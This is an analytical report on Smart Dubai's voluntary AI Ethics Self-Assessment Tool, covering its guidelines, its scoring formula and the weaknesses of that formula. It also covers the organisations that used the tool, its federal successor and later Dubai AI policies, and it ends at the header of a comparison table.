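# Smart Dubai's AI Ethics Self-Assessment Tool

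## What is the tool, and why did Dubai make it?

The AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool is an online questionnaire that organisations use to rate their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems against a set of ethics guidelines. Smart Dubai, the digital office of the government of Dubai, published it on 8 January 2019 as part of the Ethical AI Toolkit. The office has been called Digital Dubai since 2021. Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Using the tool is voluntary, and Smart Dubai does not check the answers.

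A user first describes the system and the kind of decisions it makes, then judges how well the system meets each guideline. The last page gives a percentage for the system's overall "ethics level". It also shows performance alerts, which count the important guidelines on which the organisation took no measures. Smart Dubai warns that even 100% "does NOT mean a system is fully ethical".

Smart Dubai had a practical interest in AI ethics because it was ordering, building and promoting AI as well as writing the ethics guidelines. Its AI Lab, which opened in March 2017 according to Cities Today's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was developing AI projects for policing, land development, education and other city services. Smart Dubai acknowledged its "dual position as a direct commissioner of AI and wider city data governor" in a call to suppliers, the *Ethical AI Toolkit request for information*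 (2020).

### Four principles, one of them scored

The toolkit has four top-level principles: ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023), which a member of Digital Dubai's staff wrote for a United Nations smart-cities initiative, gives the fullest statement of them. The ethics principle calls for AI systems that are fair, accountable, transparent and "as explainable as technically possible". Under the security principle, AI systems will be safe, secure and controllable by humans, and should not be able to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously. The humanity principle calls for giving AI human values, making it benefit society, and planning for a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent. The inclusiveness principle covers a mix of topics: global governance of AI, sharing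 its benefits throughout society, human freedom and dignity, and privacy.

The guidelines come below the principles and expand only the first one. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the toolkit's home page, groups the guidelines under four headings: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a later federal document that drew on Dubai's guidelines, illustrates what they look like in practice, though its wording may differ from the 2019 version. On fairness, it advises organisations not to train a system on data that is unlikely to represent the people the system will affect. Its example is a recruitment tool that learns from a company's existing employees, most of whom share one ethnic background, and so comes to filter applicants by name and nationality. Testing could expose the fault, and better-balanced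 training data could correct it. On accountability, it advises organisations that use AI to inform significant decisions to give the people affected a way to challenge those decisions.

The questionnaire comes last and has one part for each of the four headings, so the tool does not score security, humanity or inclusiveness. This is a large omission because safety falls under the security principle and privacy under inclusiveness. A system that protected personal data poorly could still get a high percentage, unless a guideline under one of the scored headings happened to cover the problem.

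Song describes the tool differently, as a set of questions about an organisation's "AI readiness" in data, technology and organisation. This looks like a mistake. The tool's instructions, Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, list the four ethics headings and contain nothing about readiness. Users rate a particular system, so an organisation with ten systems would have to fill in the questionnaire ten times.

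### Who should use it, and when

Smart Dubai intended the toolkit for three kinds of user. Government entities could apply it to AI they buy or develop, and private firms, from startups to large enterprises, could apply it to AI they supply to government or to their own customers. The third group was individuals interested in how a city uses AI ethically, who would mostly just read the toolkit because they have no system to rate.

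The questionnaire is for AI developer organisations and AI operator organisations. A developer organisation determines the purpose of an AI system, or designs, builds or maintains it. An operator organisation uses the system in its work or to provide a service. The UAE Government's 2022 text gives the example of a company that develops a facial recognition system and sells it to a country's border force, which uses it to identify suspicious people. The company is the developer organisation and the border force is the operator organisation. If the border force had built the system itself, it would have been both.

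The distinction between developers and operators matters because an organisation that buys an AI system still has ethical duties of its own. Under the federal definitions, an organisation is an operator whether it built or bought its system, and some guidelines give developers and operators separate duties. For example, developers should base their systems on sound academic or industrial research, and operators should use only systems based on such research.

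The same federal text defines what counts as an AI system. The definition excludes a government chatbot that follows pre-programmed rules and gives pre-written replies, but would include one that adjusted its treatment of customers based on past cases. On this reading, a good deal of ordinary government automation, including some that makes decisions about people, falls outside the toolkit's scope.

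Smart Dubai wanted teams to start using the tool when they first had an idea for a system, and to keep using it through development and maintenance. The questionnaire was meant to get a team thinking about ethical problems before they arose, point it to the guidelines that mattered for its system, and suggest possible remedies. Starting early makes sense because a team that has built nothing can still change its data or drop the project. But at that stage the team can only rate its intentions, so we can learn little about the finished system from the score unless the team repeats the assessment later.

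### The consultation and the advisory board

A first draft of the guidelines existed by November 2018. Aisha bin Bishr, then Smart Dubai's director general, told Corkery at a Google conference in Amsterdam that it was "much aligned" with the seven AI principles Google had published that year, but gave no details (*How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'*). Google had drawn up its principles after employees protested against its work on drone strikes for the US military.

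Smart Dubai then compared its draft with other work in the field and gathered comments. In the launch announcement, Smart Dubai (2019) named seven of the government bodies it had consulted: the authorities for health, roads and transport, electricity and water, and telecommunications, and the city's municipality, land department and electronic security centre. From the private sector it named Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms company Etisalat and the professional services firm PwC. The list may be incomplete, but it contains only public authorities and companies, with no group representing the people about whom AI systems make decisions. Smart Dubai did not describe in the announcement what the participants asked for or what it changed as a result.

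The office also promised an AI Ethics Advisory Board to review the guidelines and help improve them. The board held the first of three planned meetings in March 2019. Its chair was Younus Al Nasser, Smart Dubai's assistant director general. Smart Dubai (2019) named eleven other members, two of them also from Smart Dubai. The rest included people from Dubai Police, the electricity and water authority, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, IBM, Microsoft, Google and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, as well as a member of an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

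The board's job was to discuss how AI ethics applied in Dubai, look for policy instruments that could keep up with the technology, and advise Smart Dubai on how to move beyond soft regulation. According to Cities Today, the board also oversaw the toolkit's future development. Its announced remit gave it no power to inspect AI systems or check scores, and Song confirms that Dubai left compliance with the principles to each organisation.

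IBM was Smart Dubai's partner in the AI Lab, took part in the consultation and sat on the board. The first draft resembled Google's principles, and Google was then consulted and given a seat on the board. This does not show that the companies softened the guidelines, and a government that wants workable advice on AI has good reason to ask the people who build it. But the tool came from a fairly small circle of officials and suppliers, most of whom had something to gain from the spread of AI in Dubai.

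### The terms of use

Smart Dubai calls the guidelines "recommended instead of compulsory", though it recommends some more strongly than others. It advises organisations not to go ahead with a system until the system reaches a certain level of ethics performance, but there is no penalty for going ahead anyway. Smart Dubai will not audit, check or regulate the self-assessments "during this time", which leaves room for checks later.

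Anyone may copy and adapt the tool, even commercially, under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence. They must credit Digital Dubai as its owner and must not suggest that the office endorses their use of it. Smart Dubai chose the licence so that other governments and companies could reuse the tool. The office takes no responsibility for misuse, and the user bears all the consequences.

An organisation can still make the toolkit mandatory for its own AI systems, as Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority later did.

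### Why voluntary?

Bin Bishr set out the main argument for the tool at its launch. She said governments, companies and non-governmental organisations understood that AI needed regulation, but the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". In the meantime, a voluntary toolkit would give organisations the guidance they needed and help regulators start learning how to oversee the technology without stifling innovation.

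The field's immaturity is a reasonable argument for publishing guidelines before passing laws, but a weaker one for having no checks. Even in a young field, a regulator that wants to learn how to oversee AI could audit a few self-assessments, without penalties, to check whether the ratings are accurate.

Smart Dubai also worried that each company would handle ethical questions in its own way. Al Nasser still gave this reason a year later, explaining in *AI self assessment tool has been used on 18 AI use cases* (2020) that the office had developed the guidelines and the tool to "avoid having every entity set its own rules". Because the standard is voluntary, it can only prevent fragmentation if most organisations choose to adopt it.

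Smart Dubai also thought that firms might hold back research because they did not know what the government would do next, and that a clear account of AI ethics would reassure them. It hoped to reassure the public too, who would see companies following advice that anyone could read online. The design seems to fall short of this second aim, because the tool's instructions include no step at which an organisation publishes its score or answers. The public can read the guidelines but has no obvious way to see whether a company follows them.

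Smart Dubai also wanted the data that people entered, which it planned to use to monitor adoption and, in time, to improve the toolkit, perhaps by letting users compare their scores with those of others. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, emphasised this reason most. In his March 2019 article *AI ethics and Dubai*, he argued that a city is closer than national and international bodies to the places where people build and use AI. The European Commission had published its own draft guidelines in December 2018, but Dubai could watch its tool in use and learn from it. Al Nasser went further and wanted the guidelines to become a blueprint from which governments could draft AI laws. However, the tool's data are unaudited ratings that organisations give themselves, so they can show which guidelines teams say they find hard but are poor evidence of how the systems behave.

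Prestige was also a motive. Smart Dubai said it expected the guidelines to raise the city's standing as a "thought leader" in the adoption of AI.

Collinge's article is also candid about the toolkit's limits. He led the development of the guidelines, according to *Andrew Collinge*, a staff profile from the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, so his doubts carry some weight. He saw "no clear path to hard(er) regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the hope of relieving firms of uncertainty. He reported the view that ethical principles for AI are too broad to mean much, and that governments should drop them and instead teach public servants to exercise good judgement alongside AI, and he wrote, "We do not necessarily disagree." He also wondered whether Smart Dubai would still be "fixating on our own AI Ethics toolkit in three years' time", since other policy instruments might suit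 the technology better.

Collinge's reason for publishing the toolkit was that it would signal that AI needs ethics if people are to adopt it widely, and that somebody has to lead and bring partners together. That is a much more modest claim than saying the tool makes AI systems more ethical, and it is easier to defend.

He was partly right about the other instruments. By 2020 Smart Dubai was asking suppliers for practical tools to deal with the "red flags" that the self-assessment raised, so that a developer who learned that a system needed better explanations could get help producing them. A year later, Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* announced a training course for government decision-makers, much as the critics of principles had recommended. It also set out plans for three trials of AI assurance, in which third parties help establish whether a system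 is fair, safe and reliable, and described this work as "going further than our existing toolkit".

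## How does a team rate its system, and what does the score mean?

A team begins on a page called "General Info & Classification", where it describes what its AI system is for. The team then uses a table to classify the system's decision type as non-significant, significant or critical. The decision type determines which guidelines apply.

### Choosing a decision type

The UAE Government's 2022 guidelines define most of these terms. According to Song, Dubai's AI Lab worked on the guidelines with the federal AI office, so the definitions are probably close to those in the 2019 toolkit.

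A decision is individually significant if it could have a significant effect on at least one person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or if it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The federal example is a company's decision to make an employee redundant. Minor decisions also count as significant if one system or organisation makes so many of them that together they have a significant effect on society or on a group within it. For example, when a website uses AI to choose which articles to show, each choice has little effect on the visitor, but if the site is popular, a bias in the system will affect many people.

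A critical decision is an individually significant decision that has a very large effect on a person or especially high stakes. It might be especially sensitive, risk heavy losses, matter to society or set an important precedent. The federal example is a court's verdict on a criminal charge that carries a life sentence.

The federal text doesn't define non-significant decisions, because it covers only systems that make or inform significant ones. By elimination, a non-significant decision has no significant effect on anyone, either on its own or as one of many. The article-choosing system's decisions would probably be non-significant on a website with few readers.

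The definitions leave a lot to the team's judgement, such as how many visitors make a website popular. They also produce an odd result for very large systems. A decision must be individually significant before it can be critical, so a system that makes billions of minor choices can never count as critical, however much it changes what a whole country reads.

The class a team chooses for its system affects which rules on appeals and audits apply. The duty to let people challenge decisions applies in full only to significant ones. For the lowest class, the advice is weaker: "AI operators should consider such procedures even for non-significant decisions." The highest class has an extra requirement: "AI systems informing critical decisions should be subject to appropriate external audit." Developers of systems that may assist critical decisions should also involve experts in social science,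 policy or a similar subject, and a human operator should verify life-and-death decisions. A team with a critical system must rate itself on whether the system has had an external audit, but no outsider checks the team's answers to the questionnaire.

### Rating the guidelines

The second component is the self-assessment, which has four parts, one for each ethics heading. For each applicable guideline, the team chooses a performance level: full, partial, none or not applicable. If it chooses "not applicable", it should explain why in the answer column.

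Under each guideline, the team then ticks the mitigation measures it has taken and answers any relevant questions under each measure. Smart Dubai describes the listed measures as baseline examples that give a team some direction and clarify the guideline. They are not exhaustive and may not suit every system, so a team can add its own.

The difference between "full" and "partial" is not always clear. One of the federal examples is a bank that uses AI to decide whether to lend to online applicants and at what interest rate. Customers can contest a decision and have a person review it, but they must justify the challenge on a form, partly to deter unfounded complaints. The guidelines say that organisations should make such procedures convenient and user-friendly. Two sensible people at the bank could disagree about whether it meets this guideline fully or only partially, and Smart Dubai's help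 text for the tool has no definition of either level that would settle the matter.

Each guideline also has a recommendation level, which the team doesn't choose. The level is high if the guideline uses "should" and moderate if it uses "should consider". For example, the guideline on giving people a way to challenge significant decisions is rated high, while the one on letting them opt out of automated decisions is rated moderate: "AI operators should consider instituting an opt-out mechanism for significant automated decisions." The UAE AI Office's *What is the self-assessment tool for*, which introduces a later federal version of the tool, has the same two levels.

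If a "should consider" guideline is taken literally, an organisation can meet it just by considering the measure. A team that discussed an opt-out for ten minutes and rejected it could honestly claim to have met the guideline in full, while a team that thinks "full" requires a working opt-out might rate the same system "none".

The wording matters most for explainability. Under the federal text, organisations "should consider" giving people access to the reasoning behind a significant decision, and "could consider" telling them in general terms how the system works. "Could consider" doesn't match either of the tool's two levels. If the 2019 guidelines had the same wording, a bank that refused to explain any of its decisions would lose relatively few points and get no performance alert for the refusal. The 2019 wording may have been stronger, since Smart Dubai, in its 2020 call to suppliers,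 treated poor explanations as something the self-assessment would flag.

### Calculating the score

A rating of "full" earns 1 point and "partial" earns 0.7. Both "none" and "not applicable" earn 0. The tool multiplies the points for each guideline by its recommendation level, adds up the results, and divides by what Smart Dubai calls the "full required score". This is presumably the total for a system with "full" on every applicable guideline. In other words:

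score = 100 × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (sum of weights)

A guideline's weight is the number for its recommendation level. Smart Dubai says that guidelines at the high level weigh more than those at the moderate level, but its help text doesn't give the numbers.

A score above 70% is "decent". A score from 50% to 70% is moderate, and Smart Dubai encourages improvements. If the score is below 50%, the team should take more mitigation measures before the project goes forward.

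The results page also lists performance alerts. An alert appears in a red box with the number of a guideline, such as 1.2.4, when the guideline applies to the decision type and has a high recommendation level but the team has taken no measures on it. The team can then look up the guideline and choose a remedy. The alerts are useful because they show the team what to improve. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, a study of pilots with a similar European checklist, found that users couldn't work this out from their score. The page also shows whether the team took extra measures, which seems to mean measures beyond those the decision type calls for.

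At one stage, teams could not download their full results automatically, and a team that needed them immediately had to contact Smart Dubai. This would have been inconvenient for teams that followed Smart Dubai's advice to repeat the assessment as their system developed.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank built its lending system itself and only ten guidelines apply. The guidelines in the table paraphrase the federal text. The ratings are invented, and the weights (2 for high and 1 for moderate) are assumed.

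| Part | Guideline | Weight | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Test the data for signs of prejudice | 2 | Full | 2 |
| Fairness | Avoid training on unrepresentative or inaccurate data | 2 | Full | 2 |
| Fairness | If groups go through different processes, consider whether this causes bias | 1 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Accountability | Give applicants a way to challenge decisions | 2 | Full | 2 |
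| Accountability | Make applicants aware of it, and make it convenient | 2 | Partial | 1.4 |
| Accountability | Check the quality of decisions as strictly as for a human lender | 2 | None | 0 |
| Accountability | Consider making particular people responsible for investigating harm | 1 | Full | 1 |
| Transparency | Tell applicants when AI has made a decision about them | 2 | Full | 2 |
| Transparency | Consider documenting the training data and the model | 1 | Full | 1 |
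| Explainability | Consider giving applicants access to the reasoning | 1 | Partial | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | **16** | | **12.1** |

The system scores 12.1 out of 16, or 75.6%, which counts as "decent". It has one alert because nobody checks the quality of its decisions.

The assumed weights make little difference here. The score would be 74% if high and moderate guidelines counted equally, and 76.4% if high ones counted three times as much.

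The "not applicable" rating matters more. The bank puts every applicant through the same process, so the guideline about different processes is irrelevant to it. But Smart Dubai defines applicability by decision type, and "not applicable" earns 0 points, so the guideline apparently still counts toward the maximum score, and the bank loses a point. If the guideline were excluded, the bank would get 12.1 out of 15, or 80.7%. If it is included, the bank can score at most 93.8%, even with full marks on every other guideline.

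This treatment is unfair to the bank, but if irrelevant guidelines were left out of the total, a team could raise its score by calling its hardest guidelines irrelevant. It would have to write an explanation, but that is a weak deterrent when nobody outside the organisation checks it. Smart Dubai's rule removes this incentive, but it also encourages teams to put "full" where "not applicable" would be more accurate.

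### What the arithmetic rewards

A team that rates itself "partial" on every guideline scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights are, because each guideline gets 0.7 of its maximum score. It also gets no alerts, because it has taken some measure on every guideline. A score of exactly 70% is "moderate", but raising just one guideline to "full" would make it "decent". This is a generous standard, because "partial" could cover anything from a token effort to a nearly complete one.

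The scoring also rewards starting something more than finishing it. Moving from "none" to "partial" earns 0.7, while moving from "partial" to "full" earns only 0.3. If the bank began occasional spot checks of its lending decisions and called this "partial", its score would rise to 84.4% and its only alert would disappear. Smart Dubai meant the tool to get teams thinking, and the scoring has some merit for that purpose, because a team that has never thought about a problem probably gains the most from starting. The scoring is much less suitable for deciding whether a system is ready to use.

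Good marks on some guidelines can also make up for ignoring others completely. If the bank ignored two of the high guidelines but were perfect on everything else in the table, it would still score 75%, and its system would be "decent". It could get that score with no way for customers to challenge decisions and no quality checks. Each guideline counts for less in a longer questionnaire, so with 30 guidelines of equal weight, a team could ignore eight and still get 73.3% if it were perfect on the rest.

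Collinge described the tool as a way to judge systems "from various ethical angles", but the formula adds the angles together and sets no minimum for any of them. The score therefore depends heavily on how many guidelines each part contains. The federal text has six numbered guidelines on fairness and seven on accountability, but only two on transparency and two on explainability. If all 17 applied and had equal weight, an organisation could do nothing about transparency or explainability and still score 76.5%. The 2019 numbers may have been different, but any scheme that adds up guidelines will have this problem when some parts are much longer than others.

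Smart Dubai's alerts partly address this, since good work elsewhere can't cancel one. Smart Dubai advises a team with an alert to take more measures on that guideline before the project goes forward, which is also its advice to teams that score below 50%. So the bank's system is rated "decent", but the office's advice is not to take it forward yet, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

But alerts have gaps too. They never appear for moderate guidelines, and a team can clear one with a token measure. It's also unclear whether marking a high guideline "not applicable" triggers an alert.

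The team's choice of decision type can matter as much as its ratings. Suppose the bank's loans include mortgages. Refusing one could have a very large effect on a family, so someone at the bank might argue that the decisions are critical. The guidelines on external audits and on involving social scientists would then also apply. If the bank had done neither, and each guideline had a weight of 2, its score would fall from 75.6% to 60.5% and its alerts would rise from one to three, even though the system itself hadn't changed. The people who choose the decision type also want a good score, and they will be most tempted to pick the less demanding type in borderline cases like this one.

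The published formula doesn't include the mitigation measures. Smart Dubai says in a note that the ratings, the measures and the answers are "not necessarily directly relevant" to one another. A team could tick no measures, answer no questions and still rate itself "full" throughout. There is a reasonable case for keeping them separate, because the listed measures are only examples and a formula that counted ticks would penalise a team that had found a better solution. But the measures and answers are the nearest thing to evidence in the questionnaire, and the tool could have used them to flag unsupported "full" ratings.

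All this makes scores hard to compare. If a stricter colleague at the bank changed every "full" in the table to "partial", the score would fall to 56.9% without any change in the facts. The tool also applies different guidelines to systems with different decision types. The benchmarking that Smart Dubai hoped to offer would therefore have reflected differences between raters as much as differences between systems.

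### What a perfect score would mean

Smart Dubai warns twice in the help text about scores of 100%, and explains that a perfect score means only that a system fully meets a "minimal set of guidelines" for its decision type.

Smart Dubai's officials were not always as careful as the help text. Express Computer's *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, an interview with Younus Al Nasser, says the toolkit's criteria "when taken together assure an ethical approach". That is wrong, because even honest full marks wouldn't cover security or privacy, which the tool doesn't score, and nobody checks whether teams answer honestly.

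The tool is easier to defend as a way to start a conversation. On the toolkit's home page, Smart Dubai calls for "a thorough and open discussion around AI ethics". Several faults in the arithmetic matter much less for this purpose. If two people at the bank disagree about whether the complaints form makes the appeal procedure inconvenient, they should discuss it, and it hardly matters whether the answer adds 1.4 points or 2. The federal guidelines make a similar point about checklists, stating that ensuring AI is trustworthy "is not about ticking boxes" but about continually identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and involving the people concerned.

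However, a percentage is much easier to put into a management rule than a discussion. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority set a minimum score on the tool for an AI project to count as successful and looks more closely at projects that fall below it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority DEWA adopts Smart Dubai’s Ethical AI Toolkit*. This gives staff a reason to take the questionnaire seriously, but also to rate themselves generously. If such a rule used only the percentage and set the minimum at 75%, the bank's lending system would pass with nobody checking its decisions.

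## Who used the tool, and what became of it?

The Dubai government has reported 31 uses of the tool, in two announcements from 2020. All were by public bodies, although Smart Dubai had wanted private firms to use it too.

| Organisation | Announcement | Systems | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads and Transport Authority | February 2020 | 15, unnamed | Unpublished |
| Smart Dubai's AI Lab, with three partners | February 2020 | 3 | Unpublished |
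| Dubai Electricity and Water Authority | November 2020 | 13 | 89.95% on average |

### The 31 systems

The Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) was the first government body to adopt the Ethical AI Toolkit, and it required all its AI systems to be assessed with it. According to Smart Dubai (2020), the tool helped the RTA find "ethical gaps that had previously gone unnoticed" in its 15 projects. RTA staff also said they had learned more about the transparency and accountability of AI systems, which made the subject easier to handle.

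The AI Lab's three projects were a system to detect and measure deterioration in emergency-room patients, a service to help people find a school, and a risk engine for customs declarations. The Lab's partners were the Dubai Health Authority, the Knowledge and Human Development Authority and Dubai Customs. The emergency-room system is probably the most serious of the 31. If it missed a deteriorating patient, the patient could die, so its decisions look critical. If they are, the guideline on external audit applies. Smart Dubai did not announce how the Lab had classified the system, what score it received or whether anyone had audited it.

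The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) named all 13 of its systems, and most deal with equipment. They forecast electricity demand and solar output, inspect solar panels, find leaks in the water network, control gas turbines and rank parts of the distribution network by how critical they are. A few deal more directly with people, including two chatbots and a tamper detector, which presumably looks for customers who interfere with their meters. If so, it could lead DEWA to accuse someone wrongly, so fairness and a right of appeal would matter much more for it than for a leak detector.

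DEWA seems to have made the toolkit part of its ordinary management more than anyone else. It set a minimum score and wrote policies and quality procedures that drew on the toolkit. According to Dubai Media Office, it planned to assess its current projects, all new ones and those finished in the previous few months.

### What an average of 89.95% implies

Dubai Media Office called DEWA's 89.95% an "average performance rate". This is probably the average of the percentages the tool produced. If so, we can work out roughly how DEWA's staff rated their systems.

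The share of "full" ratings is lowest if staff rated everything else "partial", which earns 0.7 points. Call that share F, weighting each guideline by its recommendation level and averaging over the 13 systems:

F + 0.7 × (1 − F) = 0.8995

F = 0.1995 ÷ 0.3 = 0.665

DEWA's staff must have rated at least 66.5% of the guidelines, by weight, as "full". If they rated any guideline "none" or "not applicable", that share must be higher, up to 89.95%. Ratings that earn no points make up at most 10.05% of the weight.

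That last figure is surprisingly low for these systems. Many of the guidelines cover duties to the people a system makes decisions about, such as telling them that AI was involved, giving them reasons and letting them appeal. A gas turbine controller doesn't make decisions about people, so I would expect a lot of "not applicable" ratings, each of which apparently lowers the score.

There are a few possible explanations. DEWA may have classed most of these systems' decisions as non-significant, so that many of the guidelines didn't apply. Its staff may have answered "full" where "not applicable" would have been more accurate, or left the irrelevant guidelines out of the total. The high average would mean something different in each case. In the first, DEWA would have scored well partly because it had fewer guidelines to meet.

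The average also doesn't show how much the scores varied. As many as four of the 13 systems could have scored below 70%, Smart Dubai's threshold for a "decent" system, if the other nine had perfect scores. DEWA did not announce the individual scores or its minimum, so we can't tell whether any system failed or what the tamper detector scored.

### How far to trust the figures

All these figures come from organisations that rated their own systems and announced the results. An organisation with a low average would have had little reason to publicise it, so the published scores are probably better than typical ones. Smart Dubai's own lab carried out three of the 31 assessments.

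Smart Dubai also reported 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages between January 2019 and February 2020, or about 44 a day across all the pages. This is very weak evidence of how much the tool was used, because visitors could have been students or journalists as easily as engineers with a system to assess, and one person could account for many visits. The number of completed questionnaires would have been a much better measure. Smart Dubai may have had that number, since it had planned to monitor adoption with the data that users entered.

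The best evidence that the tool did some good is Smart Dubai's claim that it helped the RTA find "ethical gaps". The claim is plausible, because a team answering a long list of questions about its system for the first time will often find something it has missed. But Smart Dubai did not say what the gaps were or whether the RTA fixed them. The gaps could have been anything from missing paperwork to a system that treated some drivers unfairly.

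Song's case study is not outside confirmation, although a United Nations initiative published it. Song worked for the Dubai Digital Authority. The reviewer, Okan Geray, chaired the UN initiative but was also a strategic planning adviser at the authority. All five people Song lists as interviewees or discussion partners, including Geray, worked for the authority or its data arm.

The case study has little new evidence either. Song repeats the February 2020 figures almost word for word, leaves out DEWA's 13 assessments and gives no later count, although the references date from April 2023. Song nevertheless concludes that the principles have led to "more responsible and beneficial AI systems". The mistaken description of the tool as a measure of "AI readiness" is harder to understand because one of the five interviewees was the product manager for the AI ethics project.

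Song writes that Dubai had seen hundreds of uses of AI in the public and private sectors before the toolkit came out. If that is right, the 31 reported assessments cover a small share of the city's AI. Other assessments may have gone unannounced, particularly at the RTA, where the toolkit was mandatory. But Digital Dubai does not seem to have published a count since 2020, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of the tool.

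### Plans for better tools and outside checks

Smart Dubai tried to improve the tool. By February 2020 it had held several usability sessions with people from Dubai's AI sector and consulted on changes to the guidelines. It called the feedback valuable but did not report what users had found difficult.

Smart Dubai's call to suppliers that year was more ambitious. Teams can only use the self-assessment to report whether they have tested their data for bias, but Smart Dubai now hoped to design and try out diagnostic tools with suppliers that would help do the testing. The tools would cover bias, fairness and explanations of how complex algorithms reach decisions, as well as data privacy, which was a welcome addition. Smart Dubai received 18 proposals from global consultancies, specialist AI companies and university start-ups, according to a press release on Zawya (2020).

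The AI Ethics Advisory Board discussed the proposals on 13 August 2020. The next step was to survey government and business to find out how many organisations would use such tools, what skills they had in-house, what they used AI for and what company boards understood by "AI". Smart Dubai also planned a closer review of AI in individual organisations, and expected both to inform future regulation. PwC, which sells audit services, gave a presentation on auditing AI at the August meeting.

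A year later the survey was under way, with help from the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 update, Digital Dubai did not mention the 18 proposals or any diagnostic tool that had come out of them. Checking demand first was sensible, but developers with a red flag from the self-assessment were still waiting for practical help as a result.

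The update's main new idea was a plan for three trials of AI assurance, which would have addressed the self-assessment's most obvious weakness, the lack of outside checks. Digital Dubai argued that audits were "integral" to the digital economy and to future public services, and cited the European Commission's proposal for heavier regulation as a sign that audits would become more common. But it told readers that it might be "some time yet" before an audit questionnaire reached their inboxes.

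It is unclear whether the trials took place. Song cites the 2021 update but reports no trials. The only later city-level policy in Song's list is a 2022 framework for synthetic data, artificial data that organisations can use in place of real personal records. Song says the list is incomplete, so Digital Dubai may have run the trials without much publicity. If it did, the trials don't seem to have led to any public scheme for checking self-assessments.

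### The federal version

The tool had more success as a model for the federal government. The UAE AI Office published its own version with a nearly identical introduction. The main changes are that users rate their systems against the UAE's guidelines instead of Dubai's, and that the AI Office is the owner.

The AI Office's federal guidelines, published in December 2022, kept Smart Dubai's statement that nobody would audit, check or regulate the assessments "during this time". In 2019 this had sounded like a temporary arrangement for a young field, but it was still in place nearly four years later.

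The UAE Government kept the four headings of Dubai's guidelines and added four principles: AI should be robust, safe and secure; centred on humans; sustainable and environmentally friendly; and protective of privacy. The AI Office says its tool uses the UAE's "Principles and Guidelines", which suggests that it covers all eight. If so, it corrects the largest omission in Dubai's version, the lack of a score for security and privacy. But if the AI Office kept Dubai's formula, a team that ignored explainability would lose even less of its score, because the tool covers more guidelines.

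The federal guidelines exclude non-significant decisions, so several of DEWA's 13 systems might fall outside them. For instance, a system that inspects solar panels has no obvious significant effect on anyone.

In December 2022, the AI Office was also still planning an "AI Seal" for companies with safe, efficient and "verified" AI. Verification would require someone to check a company's claims, so the seal could have provided the outside scrutiny that both versions of the self-assessment lack.

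Al Nasser had wanted Dubai's guidelines to become a blueprint for AI laws, but the federal government copied them into another set of voluntary guidelines.

### Where the tool stands now

Dubai's more recent AI policies have mostly taken other approaches. Dubai Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024), for example, commits the authority to following the UAE's AI strategy, "the AI Ethics Guidelines" and an AI security policy from the Dubai Electronic Security Centre. It also commits the authority to complying with ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Outside auditors can certify compliance, which makes the standard a stronger check than a self-assessment, though it concerns the organisation's management more than the ethics of any one system.

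In April 2025, Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation launched an AI Policy for Government Entities, a single framework for using AI in every government department. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) lists the policy's foundations as explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Only explainability is also one of the tool's four headings. The policy grew out of a commitment at a government AI retreat in 2024, and a longer press release on Zawya describes its aim as "ethical, scalable, and transparent" use of AI. Neither announcement mentions the tool. The policy may still require or recommend a self-assessment, but if the tool were central to it, the announcements would probably have said so.

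The AI Integration Matrix, which Digital Dubai published in April 2026, has a different purpose. It sorts uses of AI into four groups by whether they serve staff or the public and whether they are agents or retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up documents to answer questions. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* says this helps government bodies decide what to invest in and avoid duplicating each other's work. Middle East AI News' *Digital Dubai introduces AI Integration Matrix for AI adoption* adds that the framework includes tools for gap analysis and planning the order of projects.

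The announcement of the matrix doesn't mention the self-assessment either, and the matrix could not replace it. Digital Dubai tells government bodies to follow ethical and regulatory frameworks, but classifying a chatbot as an "external agent" doesn't show whether it treats people fairly. The matrix's four groups also would not fit many of the systems from 2020. DEWA's turbine controller, for example, neither answers questions from documents nor supports office work.

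The Dubai government is using much more AI, with more than 90 applications running in 20 government bodies by November 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) and TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026). Digital Dubai had said in April that the matrix had guided more than 100 AI systems in its own work alone, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of a system. This makes it hard to say what share of the government's AI has ever been assessed with the tool.

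Digital Dubai does not seem to have withdrawn the tool. Its results page was apparently still online on the old Smart Dubai website in November 2025, nearly seven years after the launch, and still carried a notice that users would be able to download their full results "very soon". The terms of use carry the office's newer name, so somebody had edited the tool's pages since 2021.

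## How does it compare with other early checklists and impact assessments?

Dubai was one of several governments to publish a questionnaire on AI ethics or algorithmic risk around 2019. Its tool can be usefully compared with four others: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the only compulsory one of the five; the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission; Singapore's Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations (ISAGO); and the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which the City and County of San Francisco helped to develop.

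| Tool | Compulsory? | What the user gets | Must users publish results? | Outside check | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
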